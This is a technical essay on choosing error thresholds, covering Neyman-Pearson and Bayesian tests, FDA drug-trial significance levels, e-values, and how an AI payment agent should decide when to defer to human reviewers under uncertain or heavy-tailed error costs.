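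Machine learning researchers call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification. The program has to learn the test from labelled examples, because nobody knows the two distributions. A hospital might cap the share of tumours that a scan-reading program misses and then minimize false alarms. The approach suits training data with a much higher proportion of tumours than ordinary practice, because each error rate is calculated only from scans with tumours or only from scans without them, so it doesn't depend on how common tumours are.

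### The Bayesian cut-off

A Bayesian decision-maker begins with prior probabilities, p₀ for the null hypothesis and p₁ for the alternative, and with costs, C₁ for a Type I error and C₂ for a Type II error. Rejecting the null hypothesis has the lower expected cost when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (p₀ × C₁) / (p₁ × C₂).

This is the same likelihood-ratio test, with a cut-off set by prior odds and costs instead of α. Before the agent looks at a payment's band, the odds that the payment is wrong are 54 to 946. Deferring a correct payment wastes one review. Making a wrong payment costs the equivalent of 20 reviews but saves the one needed for a deferral, so the net loss is 19. The cut-off is therefore (54 / 946) × 19, or 1.08, and the agent should make the payments in bands A and B. Chow's rule gives the same answer because it is the same calculation in terms of error probabilities. Like the other limits,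 the 20% cap implies a cost per error, which here is 10 reviews.

The two schools therefore agree on the form of the test but disagree about how to choose the cut-off. Fixing α has the advantage of requiring neither a prior nor a judgment of how bad each kind of error is. Experts who disagree about how likely a new drug is to work, or how bad its side effects would be, can still agree that no more than 2.5% of useless drugs will pass the test.

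Neyman and Pearson thought the consequences of errors were relevant. In the 1933 paper, they compared a test to a court trial, where the relative seriousness of convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one depends on what follows from each mistake. They left it to the investigator to decide how to balance the two errors.

*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) traces the idea of describing tests by their losses and expected losses, instead of their errors and error rates, to a 1939 paper by Abraham Wald. For instance, a 5% significance level is equivalent to limiting the expected loss under the null hypothesis to 1 when a false rejection has a loss of 20. In Wald's framework, people who can specify their losses but have no prior can choose the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

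### What a fixed level leaves out

Bayesian critics object that the same significance level means different things in small and large samples. Dennis Lindley made the point famous in 1957 by showing that a result can be significant at a fixed level and still leave the null hypothesis very probable if the sample is large enough.

We can quantify this with the model of drug trials in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). Suppose a drug either does nothing or improves patients' results by one eighth of a standard deviation, and both are equally likely. In a trial with 1,000 patients taking the drug and 1,000 taking a placebo, a 2.5% Type I error rate comes with a Type II error rate of about 20%. If the two errors were equally harmful, accepting a rate of about 8% for each would be better.

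With 4,000 patients in each group, a 2.5% Type I error rate gives a Type II error rate of only about 0.01%. If the two errors had equal costs, each rate should now be 0.26%. A result that barely passes at the 2.5% level is over 100 times more likely if the drug does nothing than if it has the assumed effect, but it would still lead to approval under the fixed-level test.

A follower of Neyman and Pearson can correctly reply that their lemma holds for any α, so an investigator may use a stricter level in a larger trial. But the investigator still needs a basis for choosing the level, and the natural candidates are the size of the trial and the losses from each type of error.

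Montazerhodjat and Lo also complain that the customary error levels are set without regard to the stakes. Drug regulators adopted the 2.5% Type I error rate and 80% power from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Wrongly scrapping a good batch of components has very different consequences from wrongly rejecting a drug for a fatal disease. The standard design also does not depend on how many patients the decision will affect.

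### Pricing the mistakes in drug approval

To replace the customary level, Montazerhodjat and Lo needed a cost for each error. They took both from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which measures illness in years lived with disability. That study weights each condition from 0, for full health, to 1, for death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, for example, and terminal cancer without medication has a weight of 0.519. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the average severity of a disease as

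(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

They used this severity as the cost, per patient, of rejecting a drug that works. They applied the same formula to the harm that medical treatment does in general and used the result, 0.07, as the cost of approving a useless drug with side effects. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so rejecting an effective drug for it is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. Prostate cancer has a severity of 0.05, partly because treatments already exist, so rejecting an effective drug for it is slightly less bad than approving a useless one.

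The model also includes harm during the trial. Patients who receive a useless drug suffer side effects, and if the drug works, each additional participant delays its release to everyone else. Assuming a 50% chance that the drug works, Montazerhodjat and Lo found the trial size and cut-off that minimized the expected cost.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.05 |
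| People with the disease | about 23,000 | about 3.7 million |
| Best number of patients per group | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best Type I rate | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Power | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave optimal significance levels of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. If we accept the model's costs, the customary 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

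The high rate for pancreatic cancer follows mainly from the harm each error does. Patients who will soon die without a new treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal by missing one that works. For prostate cancer, the two errors do nearly equal harm, and the low rate comes from the size of the trial. The disease is common and relatively mild, which justifies a larger and slower trial, and a larger trial allows a stricter level. With the same harms but only 1,027 patients per group, the model's formula gives a best Type I rate of about 6%.

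Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from a customary trial to the disease for which it would be best, much as we can work backwards from a target error rate to the penalty it implies for an error. They found that a trial with a 2.5% Type I error rate and 90% power is best for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02. All 25 deadly diseases they studied are more severe than that.

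However, the exact rates depend heavily on the assumptions. If the prior chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best Type I rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely than not to win approval. The model also assumes that rejecting an effective drug does as much harm as the whole burden of the disease, although most drugs relieve only part of it. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed a tenth of the burden, the two errors would do about equal harm, and the best rate for a trial of the same size would be about 8%, still more than three times the customary level. The analysis therefore makes a good case for varying the rate by disease, but a much weaker one for any particular rate.

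### Three kinds of success criterion

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). In conventional trials, the agency almost always expects a Type I rate of at most 2.5% across all the primary and secondary questions. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds instead when

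Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c, each of which resembles a way of setting an abstention threshold.

| FDA's approach | How the sponsor justifies the criterion | Closest abstention rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration to the Type I error rate | Useless drugs would pass no more than, typically, 2.5% of the time | A target error rate |
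| Direct interpretation of the probability | A chance of 1 − c that the drug is ineffective is small enough in this context | A fixed cut-off on each case's error probability |
| Benefit-risk assessment or decision theory | The benefit outweighs the drug's risks, or the criterion minimizes expected loss | Chow's rule |

The FDA considers the first approach suitable for trials that adapt as results arrive or use a prior with little information. The second requires a prior that accurately summarizes the existing evidence, such as earlier trials of the same drug. Under the third, the loss can account for the harm from approving an ineffective drug, the harm from rejecting an effective one, and the seriousness of the disease. A sponsor could therefore propose a criterion like Montazerhodjat and Lo's, although the guidance is a nonbinding draft.

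For trials that don't have to meet a Type I error limit, the FDA suggests estimating the probability of a correct decision. The sponsor simulates many trials, drawing each effect size from a prior. The sponsor then takes the trials with a positive result and calculates the share in which the drug worked. One minus this share is the selective risk of approval.

Statisticians disagree about how far the FDA should move away from fixed error rates. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) support the change in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* and call it a major break from the past. A Type I error rate is calculated by assuming the drug has no effect, and they point out that strong earlier evidence may already contradict that assumption. They accept a limit on the Type I error rate for trials with uninformative priors, where a Bayesian analysis works much like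 a conventional one.

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, objects even to that combination. Ji reports in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) that Harrell argues decision-makers need the probability that a drug works given the data, and that tying this probability to a long-run Type I error rate causes confusion. Ji adds that the exact effect of such calibration on Bayesian decisions is still unclear. Harrell still welcomed the FDA's draft guidance in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) because it gave purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance a place at the agency for the first time.

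Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that Bayesian methods can weaken standards of evidence by giving up benefits of randomization, letting sponsors bring in their own priors and relying on assumptions that nobody can verify. Gelman (2026) answers in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* that a Bayesian analysis still makes full use of randomization. He concedes that a bad prior can lead to a bad conclusion, and agrees that sponsors should also report the results without an informative prior.

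The worry about sponsors is the most serious of these, because a company that profits from approval has a reason to choose an optimistic prior. Calibrating to a Type I error rate offers some protection. If an optimistic prior helps useless drugs pass, the simulations will show it, and the sponsor will have to raise c. A company that sells an AI agent has a similar interest in assuming that errors do little harm, and a limit on the measured error rate would restrain it in the same way.

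A fixed level doesn't guarantee consistent decisions, though. In a survey of 912 applications cited by Gelman and colleagues, the FDA didn't consistently refer to its earlier reasoning, and some later approvals rested on new interpretations of old evidence.

### When the stakes change after the results are in

Neyman and Pearson's guarantee requires the investigator to set the significance level before seeing the data. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, give the example of an epidemiologist who looks at the p-value first and, if it is no more than 10%, declares the result significant at exactly that level. She may report a level of 1%, but her procedure rejects a true null hypothesis 10% of the time.

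Grünwald shows the harm this habit can do when stronger evidence leads to more drastic action. Suppose health officials want an expected loss of at most 1 if a vaccine is ineffective. They treat the p-value as a chosen error rate and take the most drastic action for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1.

| Action | Loss if the vaccine is ineffective | Largest p-value that allows it |
|---|---|---|
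| Vaccinate everyone over 60 | 20 | 5% |
| Vaccinate everyone over 40 | 100 | 1% |
| Vaccinate the whole population | 500 | 0.2% |

If the vaccine is ineffective, every p-value is equally likely. The officials therefore choose the first action 4% of the time, the second 0.8% and the third 0.2%. Their expected loss is 4% × 20 + 0.8% × 100 + 0.2% × 500, which is 2.6 times the limit, even though they fixed all the losses in advance.

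In Grünwald's second example, the data determine which single action the officials consider. They consider vaccinating the over-60s if the p-value is above 2%, the over-40s if it is between 0.1% and 2%, and everyone if it is below 0.1%. Grünwald gives an expected loss of 3 times the limit, but that figure includes vaccinating the over-40s at p-values between 1% and 2%, which the officials' rule forbids. Without those cases, the expected loss is 3% × 20 + 0.9% × 100 + 0.1% × 500, which is still twice the limit. Grünwald also shows that the expected loss can grow without bound as the number of possible actions increases.

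His remedy is to replace the p-value with an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio in Neyman and Pearson's lemma is one example. The officials take the most drastic action whose loss under the null hypothesis is at most the e-value times the limit. Since the e-value averages at most 1 under that hypothesis, their expected loss stays within the limit. This holds however they came to consider those actions, provided they chose the formula for the e-value before seeing the data.

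This flexibility reduces the test's power, because at a 2.5% level the e-value must reach 1/0.025, or 40, before the investigator can reject the null hypothesis. In the trial with 1,000 patients per group, using the likelihood ratio as the e-value would cut the power from about 80% to 53%. Investigators who are sure that the stakes won't change are better off with the ordinary test.

Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, explains that an e-value guarantees that the ratio of the actual error rate to the reported level averages at most 1 over all the levels an investigator might report. If the investigator chooses the level after seeing the data, the error rate among reports of 1% may therefore be higher than 1%. Koning proves that this guarantee is the only definition of validity that meets three conditions. It must depend only on how often each decision occurs, and it must agree with ordinary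 testing when the level is fixed. Choosing blindly among valid tests must also give a valid procedure, and choosing blindly among invalid ones an invalid procedure. Some other researchers instead require the overall chance of a false rejection to be no more than the average reported level.

The same problem can arise when a company calibrates an agent. In Learn-then-Test, the null hypothesis is that a threshold's error rate exceeds the target, so δ, the accepted chance of approving a bad threshold, is a Type I error rate. With a 2% target, the p-value for acting on band A alone was 0.2%. A company that had set δ at 5% might see this and advertise 99.8% confidence, which would repeat the epidemiologist's mistake. If customers may later ask for more confidence, the company should either set a stricter δ at the start or calibrate with e-values.

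Chow's rule doesn't have this difficulty as long as the agent's probabilities are right, because a new error cost changes the threshold but not the chance that a payment is wrong.

### How far the precedent applies to agents

Drug approval and abstention both involve two kinds of error with unequal costs, and in both an outsider may have to check the decisions of a company with a stake in the outcome. The drug analysis suggests that a single error limit for all cases is hard to defend, which supports setting one limit for payments the bank can recall and another for payments it can't. The dispute over priors suggests that an outsider should check any costs and probabilities supplied by an interested party, whichever method the designer prefers.

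A 2.5% Type I rate in a drug trial and a 2.5% limit on selective risk restrict different quantities. The Type I rate is the share of useless drugs that the regulator approves. Selective risk would be the share of approved drugs that are useless, which also depends on what share of the tested drugs work. With a 2.5% Type I rate and 90% power, about 2.7% of approved drugs are useless if half of those tested work. If only one in ten works, the figure is 20%.

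For the company, the Type I rate is instead higher than the selective risk. When the agent acts on bands A and B, it makes 9 of the 54 wrong payments, a Type I rate of 17%, but its selective risk is 1.1%. Suppose the number of wrong payments in every 1,000 doubles to 108, while correct and wrong payments each remain spread across the bands as before. The Type I rate is still 17%, but selective risk rises to 2.4%. Band B's error probability also rises, from 3% to about 6%, so under Chow's rule the agent should now defer those payments. A company that monitored only the Type I rate would not notice the increase in errors.

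Caution also has different consequences for drugs and payments. A drug that fails its trial may never reach the patients it would have helped, and Montazerhodjat and Lo had to estimate that loss from national health statistics. A correct payment that the agent defers usually still goes out, after a review that costs 5 euros. The company therefore knows the cost of deferring fairly well, which makes Chow's rule easier to apply to payments than to drugs. The company still has to estimate the cost of a wrong payment, without anything like a national burden-of-disease study to consult.

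## When the costs are known only roughly

Chow's rule requires an error cost, and few companies have a reliable figure. A company that guesses the cost is also guessing the threshold. This matters to the extent that changing the guess changes the agent's decisions.

### How precise the figure must be

The agent in the running example acts on bands A and B at any error cost between 10 and about 33 reviews. If the true cost is 20 reviews, the company could estimate it as low as 10 or as high as 30 without losing anything.

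Larger errors in estimating the cost do raise the total. A company that put the cost at 9 reviews would let the agent act on band C too, which raises the total from 380 reviews to 480. One that put it at 100, five times too high, would let the agent act only on band A, for a total of 460. One that put it at 3 would let the agent act on bands A to D, for a total of 720.

Small mistakes are cheap because they change decisions only on cases near the threshold, where acting and deferring cost almost the same. Suppose the company sets the threshold too high or too low by Δ, and there are f cases per unit of error probability in that region. The extra cost is then

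½ × f × L × Δ²,

where L is the true error cost. Take 1,000 problems with error probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an error cost of 5 deferrals. The right threshold is 20%, and the total cost is 900 deferrals. A threshold of 25% adds only about 6. A threshold of 40%, the result of halving the error cost, adds 100.

When reviewers make mistakes, the error cost matters less. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a review rule that includes the chance r that an error remains after review. As an error probability, its threshold is r + c/L, and only c/L depends on the error cost. With a perfect reviewer, acting on bands A and B is best over a threefold range of error costs. If reviewers leave 2% of payments wrong, it is best over an eightfold range, when an error costs between 12.5 and 100 times as much as a review. According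 to the paper, designers must estimate these quantities or set them through a documented policy process.

When reviewers are scarce, the exact cost of an error may not matter. Yu and colleagues prove that a company with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected saving. If all errors cost the same, those are the cases with the highest error probability, whatever an error costs. A company that can review only 100 payments should therefore review bands D and E whenever an error costs more than 4 reviews.

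### Why the average is enough

A company that minimizes expected loss doesn't need to know the exact cost of each error, only the average. Let W be 1 if a proposed payment is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let L be the uncertain cost of the error. The loss from acting is W × L, and its expected value is

E[W × L] = P(W = 1) × E[L | W = 1] = p × m,

where m is the mean cost of an error on that payment, given that the payment is wrong. The agent should defer when p × m > c. The spread of possible costs doesn't appear in the rule. If the deferral cost is uncertain too, its mean takes the place of c.

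Suppose every wrong payment costs as much as either 5 reviews or 200, and the company considers the two figures equally likely. The mean cost is 102.5 reviews, so the threshold is about 1%. The agent should then act only on band A, at an expected total cost of about 708 reviews. The company must average the costs rather than the thresholds. The thresholds for the two costs are 20% and 0.5%, and using their average of about 10% would let the agent act on band C as well, raising the expected total cost to about 2,048 reviews.

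If the cost is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 200, its mean is about 53, because the high values raise the average, and the agent should act on band A alone. People who think in orders of magnitude can make a similar mistake by using the midpoint of that scale, about 32. The agent would then act on band B as well.

The same calculation gives the value of better information. If the company could learn whether the cost was 5 or 200 before setting the threshold, its total cost would equal that of 195 reviews in the first case and 1,000 in the second, or about 598 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 110 reviews, or 550 euros, per 1,000 payments.

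The mean must be taken over wrong payments, though, and it differs from the mean over all payments when the payments with costlier errors are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose an error costs 38 reviews on half the payments in band B and 2 on the other half, an average of 20. The high-cost half is wrong 5.5% of the time and the low-cost half 0.5%, an average of 3%. Multiplying the two averages gives an expected loss of 0.6 reviews per payment, so the agent would act. But nearly all the errors fall in the high-cost half, so the average error costs 35 reviews and the expected loss is 1.05. The agent should therefore defer the whole band, or only the high-cost half if it can tell the two halves apart.

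The mean cost is also not enough for a risk-averse company. Suppose the agent acts on bands A and B and makes 9 errors. If every error has the same unknown cost, with an even chance of being 5 or 200 reviews, the total is either 45 or 1,800 reviews. If each error's cost is instead independently 5 or 200, the total will be between 630 and 1,215 about four times in five. The expected total is the same in both cases, but a company that couldn't survive a loss of 1,800 reviews has reason to care about the difference. The argument also assumes that the mean is finite, which may not be true for heavy-tailed costs.

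### When there is only a range

Some companies may be unwilling to name even an average error cost. Suppose ours will say only that a wrong payment costs between 5 and 200 times as much as a review. It can then compare policies by their regret, which is a policy's cost minus the cost of the best policy for the true error cost. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's largest regret always occurs at one end of the range, so the company has to check only those two error costs for each policy.

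| Agent acts on | Total cost if an error costs 5 | Total cost if an error costs 200 | Largest regret | Largest ratio to the best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 805 | 5.13 |
| A | 415 | 1,000 | 220 | 2.13 |
| A and B | 245 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| A to C | 195 | 3,900 | 2,900 | 3.90 |
| A to D | 210 | 6,840 | 5,840 | 6.84 |
| Everything | 270 | 10,800 | 9,800 | 10.80 |

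Acting on band A alone is clearly best when policies are judged by their largest regret, but acting on A and B is slightly better when they are judged by the ratio of their cost to the best achievable cost. This is because a regret of 1,000 reviews doubles the cost when the best policy costs 1,000, while a regret of 220 more than doubles it when the best policy costs 195.

The right measure depends on what the company is unsure about. If it knows that a review costs 5 euros and is unsure only of the cost of an error, the largest regrets are 1,100 euros for A alone and 5,000 euros for A and B, so it should act on A alone. But the same range of ratios could arise if the company knows that an error costs 100 euros and is unsure whether a review costs 50 cents or 20 euros. The largest regrets are then 4,400 euros for A alone and 1,000 euros for A and B, so it should act on both. The ratio to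 the best cost is the same in both situations because the units cancel, so it doesn't reflect how much money is at stake. A company that bears the losses itself should measure regret in euros. The ratio to the best cost suits a company that doesn't know either cost in euros.

Randomizing within a band lowers both worst cases. If the agent makes all the payments in band A and about 38 of the 200 in band B, chosen at random, the largest regret falls from 220 reviews to 188. If it instead makes about 120 of the payments in band B, the largest ratio falls to 1.60.

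However, a drawback of minimax regret is that ruling out policies the company would not have chosen can change its choice. Suppose the range is 5 to 65 reviews and the company acts on all of a band or none of it. Acting on A and B has a largest regret of 190, against 220 for A alone, so the company chooses A and B. Then an auditor forbids it to act on band C or anything riskier. The best available policy at a cost of 5 is now A and B, so the largest regret of A alone falls to 170, below the 190 for A and B, and the company stops acting on band B. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that such effects can even make pairwise preferences circular, so that y beats x, z beats y and x beats z.

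Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, minimize the largest total cost over a list of possible cost settings, rather than the largest regret. If one setting has the highest cost for every kind of mistake, only that setting affects the choice of classifier. In our example, the company would plan for an error cost of 200 and ignore the rest of the range.

The method is more useful when no single setting is worst. Suppose the company must use one threshold for an agent that may serve either of two clients. For the first, a review costs 5 euros and an error 100. For the second, a review costs 15 euros and an error 50. Acting on A and B is best for the first client but costs 3,450 euros with the second. Acting on A to D is best for the second but costs 3,600 euros with the first. Acting on A to C costs 2,400 or 2,450 euros, depending on the client, which is close to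 the best compromise. Wang and Tang prove that for any number of settings, the answer is either the best policy for one of them or the best compromise between two.

A company that has any idea which costs are more likely should use that knowledge to estimate a mean cost. Minimax rules depend only on the ends of the range, which are often the figures the company has thought about least.

### Comparing agents before the cost is settled

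A company can often choose between agents without knowing the error cost. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot a classifier's expected cost against a scale that combines how common each class is with how much its errors cost. A classifier with a fixed threshold appears as a straight line, and the lowest line at each point shows which classifier has the lowest expected cost there. If one classifier's line is below another's everywhere, the company can discard the classifier with the higher line before it knows any costs.

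The same reasoning applies to payments. Our agent needs 200 reviews and makes 9 errors when it acts on A and B. Suppose a rival needs 220 reviews and makes 5 errors. The rival is cheaper whenever an error costs more than 5 reviews, so the company can choose it without knowing where in its range the true cost lies.

Cost curves also show when a system isn't worth using. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published comparison of classifiers on sonar data, which had used cost ratios up to 10 to 1. At 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, always giving the same answer would have done at least as well as the classifiers. *Papers Describing Cost Curves*, Holte's bibliography, lists an extension to classifiers that can abstain.

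When the lines cross, the designer can average over the plausible costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) averages regret over a bounded range of cost ratios. In medicine, the range excludes thresholds so low that the harms of intervening outweigh any realistic benefit, and thresholds so high that no patient would demand that much certainty. The paper treats every ratio in the range as equally likely, and also gives a version that spreads the weight evenly over log-odds.

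Which cost our company holds fixed affects when the agent should act. If the company fixes the cost of a review and spreads the cost of an error evenly from 5 to 200 reviews, the agent should act only on band A. If it fixes the cost of an error and spreads the cost of a review evenly from 0.5% to 20% of that amount, the agent should act on bands A to C, even though the two ranges contain the same ratios.

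*ECUASₙ* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) also averages over deferral costs, with weights set by a parameter n. At n = 0, low deferral costs get the most weight, so confident errors are penalized heavily. For a system with very many possible answers, a wrong answer with a stated error probability of 0.5% scores 5.3, while one stated at 50% scores 1.2. At n = 1, the scores are 2.0 and 1.25. The paper recommends n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, so the designer must still judge roughly how bad errors are.

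More accurate probabilities help whatever the costs are. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a system uses two reports on whether an answer is faulty to decide whether to send it for review. Using the true probability that the answer is faulty minimizes the avoidable expense for every ratio of review cost to error cost. A company can therefore improve its agent's estimates before it settles the costs.

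*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) puts this into practice by training a predictor once and deriving a separate deferral policy for each cost of human help. In sarcasm detection, one of its tasks, the neural version did better than the comparison method at every cost reported. However, the researchers retrained the predictor when they lowered the accuracy of the AI's advice from about 80% to 70% or 60%.

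### What can replace the missing cost

Other methods use a substitute for the cost when training the classifier or choosing the threshold. Liu and Zhou (2012), in *Towards Cost-Sensitive Learning for Real-World Applications*, ask the designer only for a range of costs. They note that experts find a range much easier to give than a precise cost, and that costs may change, for example when a new competitor appears. Their method trains a classifier to do well at the highest cost in the range, then selects its settings by their performance at the midpoint. In the experiments for *Learning with Cost Intervals*, this did significantly better than training a standard classifier on the lowest, middle or highest cost.

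Liu and Zhou also consider the case where the designer knows the distribution of costs. They draw a random cost for each training example, train a classifier, repeat this several times and combine the results. They say that using the expected cost instead is generally not optimal. The proof above still applies to their setup, because their loss rises in proportion to the cost of the more serious error and they draw costs independently of the cases, so the expected loss equals the loss at the expected cost. Any gain must therefore come from how the classifiers learn, for instance from combining several of them.

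Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, replace the costs with two limits, one on the share of positive cases the system may defer and one on the share of negative cases. Within these limits, they maximize the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a system separates the two classes. They compared this method with Pietraszek's model, which limits only the overall share of deferrals. They set the limits for both methods at 30% and tested them on abalone data in which 8% of cases were positive. Pietraszek's model, with equal error costs, deferred 73% of the positive cases and correctly identified 26% of the rest. The new method deferred 28% of the positive cases and correctly identified 83% of the rest.

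That comparison favors the new method, because few people would use equal costs when the rare cases are the important ones. Guan and colleagues also ran Pietraszek's model with the cost of a missed positive set to twice that of a false alarm. The model still deferred 42% of the positives, but it recognized 73% of the rest. Its area under the curve rose from 0.78 to 0.89, the same as the new method's. Even a rough cost estimate recovered most of the performance the model had lost under equal costs.

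Zhang and Hu (2013), in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, choose thresholds that maximize mutual information, which measures how much a system's decisions reveal about the true answers. This requires no costs or limits. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, argue that a system shouldn't defer significantly more right answers than wrong ones. Among the thresholds that pass a statistical test of this, they pick the one with the highest accuracy on the answered cases. In two of their artificial datasets, this accuracy was 7 and 11.6 percentage points higher than when the system answered everything.

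The table applies these ideas to the payments, keeping each band whole. For mutual information, deferring counts as predicting that a payment is wrong.

| Method | What replaces the error cost | Agent acts on | Implied price of an error (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhou | The top of the range 5 to 200, with the midpoint to break ties | A | 33 to 200 |
| Guan and colleagues | Separate limits on deferrals of right and wrong payments | Depends on the limits | Depends on the limits |
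| Zhang and Hu | Mutual information | A and B | 10 to 33 |
| Kashani Motlagh and colleagues | No more than about half the deferred payments may be right | A to D | 2 to 4 |

Each of these methods still sets a cost for errors relative to deferrals. Under the last one, the agent defers only band E, because 65 of the 100 payments in D and E together are right. That method makes sense if a deferral costs about as much as an error, but by the company's own figure an error costs as much as 20 reviews. At that figure, the policy costs the equivalent of 720 reviews instead of 380.

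Zhang and Hu acknowledge that cost information is "hiding" in their measure and show how to recover the equivalent costs for two-class problems. But those costs depend on the data. If the company moves most of its simplest payments to standing orders, leaving 100 in band A, maximising mutual information means acting on bands A to C instead of A and B. The implied cost of an error falls below that of 10 reviews, although a wrong payment does as much harm as before.

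### When the deferral cost is uncertain

The cost of deferring can also be unknown, especially because an agent often defers to another decision-maker rather than to a fallback with a fixed cost, as Lin and colleagues point out. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), the system queries the cost of using each expert during training, and each query uses part of a limited budget.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), experts have limited capacity and a queue, so the right threshold changes with the time and the backlog. The system also has to learn how often it is right at each confidence level, but only accurately enough to tell which side of the current threshold each level falls on. The paper's worst-case guarantee still holds when the system must also learn how much capacity the experts have.

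A company can also ignore any cost it pays whether the agent acts or abstains. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) notes that the choice depends only on the differences between the costs of actions, so an error common to all the costs does not change it. If the bank charges the same fee whether the agent or a reviewer makes a payment, the company can leave the fee out.

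### Is a target error rate safer?

Supporters of error-rate targets argue that if the company can't say whether a wrong payment costs as much as 5 reviews or 200, it should stop trying to estimate the cost and limit the error rate instead. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) objects that existing methods based on a cost of abstaining give no clear guidance on how to guarantee a level of accuracy with as few abstentions as possible. A careful cost estimate is little help to a customer who needs that guarantee.

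But a target of at most 2% errors among the payments the agent makes still implies a cost of 10 reviews per error, near the bottom of the company's range. If an error actually costs 200 reviews, the policy costs about 3,660 reviews, while acting on band A alone would have cost 1,000. The policy's largest regret is therefore about 2,660 reviews, worse than that of acting on A and B. A stricter target would do better, but the company can't tell how strict to be without considering what errors might cost. Zhang and Hu similarly point out that limits on deferrals are hard to set without prior knowledge.

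Even a very rough range of costs can rule out some targets. If an error costs as much as 5 reviews, the best policy has a selective risk of 2.1%, and if it costs as much as 200, acting on band A has a selective risk of 0.5%. A company that accepts this range should reject a 3% target, because no error cost within the range would justify it. If the company needs a target for a contract, it can derive one from its estimate of the mean cost.

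## When a few errors could be catastrophic

Chow's rule needs only the mean cost of an error, but losses the company has never seen may account for most of that mean. The mean can be infinite, in which case the rule has no usable error cost.

### How rare losses set the mean

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of such costs. It has a minimum value and a tail index, which determines how quickly large values become rare. If an error costs at least 10 reviews and the tail index is a, the chance that it costs more than x reviews is

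P(L > x) = (10 / x)^a, for any x of at least 10.

Errors that cost more than 1,000 reviews are 100 times rarer than errors that cost more than 100 if the index is 2, but only 10 times rarer if it is 1. The mean cost of an error is 10a / (a − 1) if the index, a, is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table again assumes that reviewers catch every error.

| Tail index | Median cost | Errors above 1,000 reviews | Mean cost | Chow's threshold | Agent acts on |
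|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 5% | A and B |
| 1.5 | 16 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 3.3% | A and B |
| 1.1 | 19 | 1 in 158 | 110 | 0.9% | A |
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 100 | Infinite | 0% | Nothing |

The cost of a typical error hardly changes from row to row, but the policy goes from acting on 800 payments to acting on none. At an index of 1, errors costing between 10 and 100 reviews add 23 reviews to the mean. Errors costing between 100 and 1,000 add another 23, because they are a tenth as common but cost ten times as much. Every further tenfold range also adds 23, so the mean is infinite. At an index of 1.1, each range adds about 79% as much as the one before, so the total converges to 110 reviews.

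If the index is 1 or below, any payment that might be wrong has an infinite expected cost, so an agent following Chow's rule never acts.

### Why past losses are a poor guide

When the tail index is 1.1, half of the mean cost of an error comes from errors that each cost more than 10,000 reviews, and only about one error in 2,000 is that expensive. An agent that acts on bands A and B makes 9 errors in 1,000 payments, so the company should expect one such loss in about 220,000 payments.

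A company with a short record will therefore usually underestimate the average cost of an error. Among records of 20 errors, nearly half contain no loss above 200 reviews, and the average cost in those records is about 30 reviews. A company with such a record would set its threshold at 3.4% and let the agent act on band B, where the true expected cost of each payment is 3.3 reviews. If the record included one loss of 10,000 reviews, the average would be over 500. The company would then defer everything, including the band A payments that the agent should make.

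Fitting a Pareto distribution to the losses doesn't remove the problem. If 100 past errors gave an estimated tail index of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.88 to 1.32. The mean loss could then be anything from 41 reviews to infinity.

An error-rate target doesn't need this estimate because it ignores the severity of errors. An agent that acts on bands A and B has a selective risk of 1.1% at every tail index, but the expected cost of its 9 errors is 180 reviews at an index of 2, 990 at an index of 1.1 and infinite at an index of 1. Separate limits for more serious classes of action help only if the company can tell beforehand which payments could go badly wrong.

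### Measuring the worst cases

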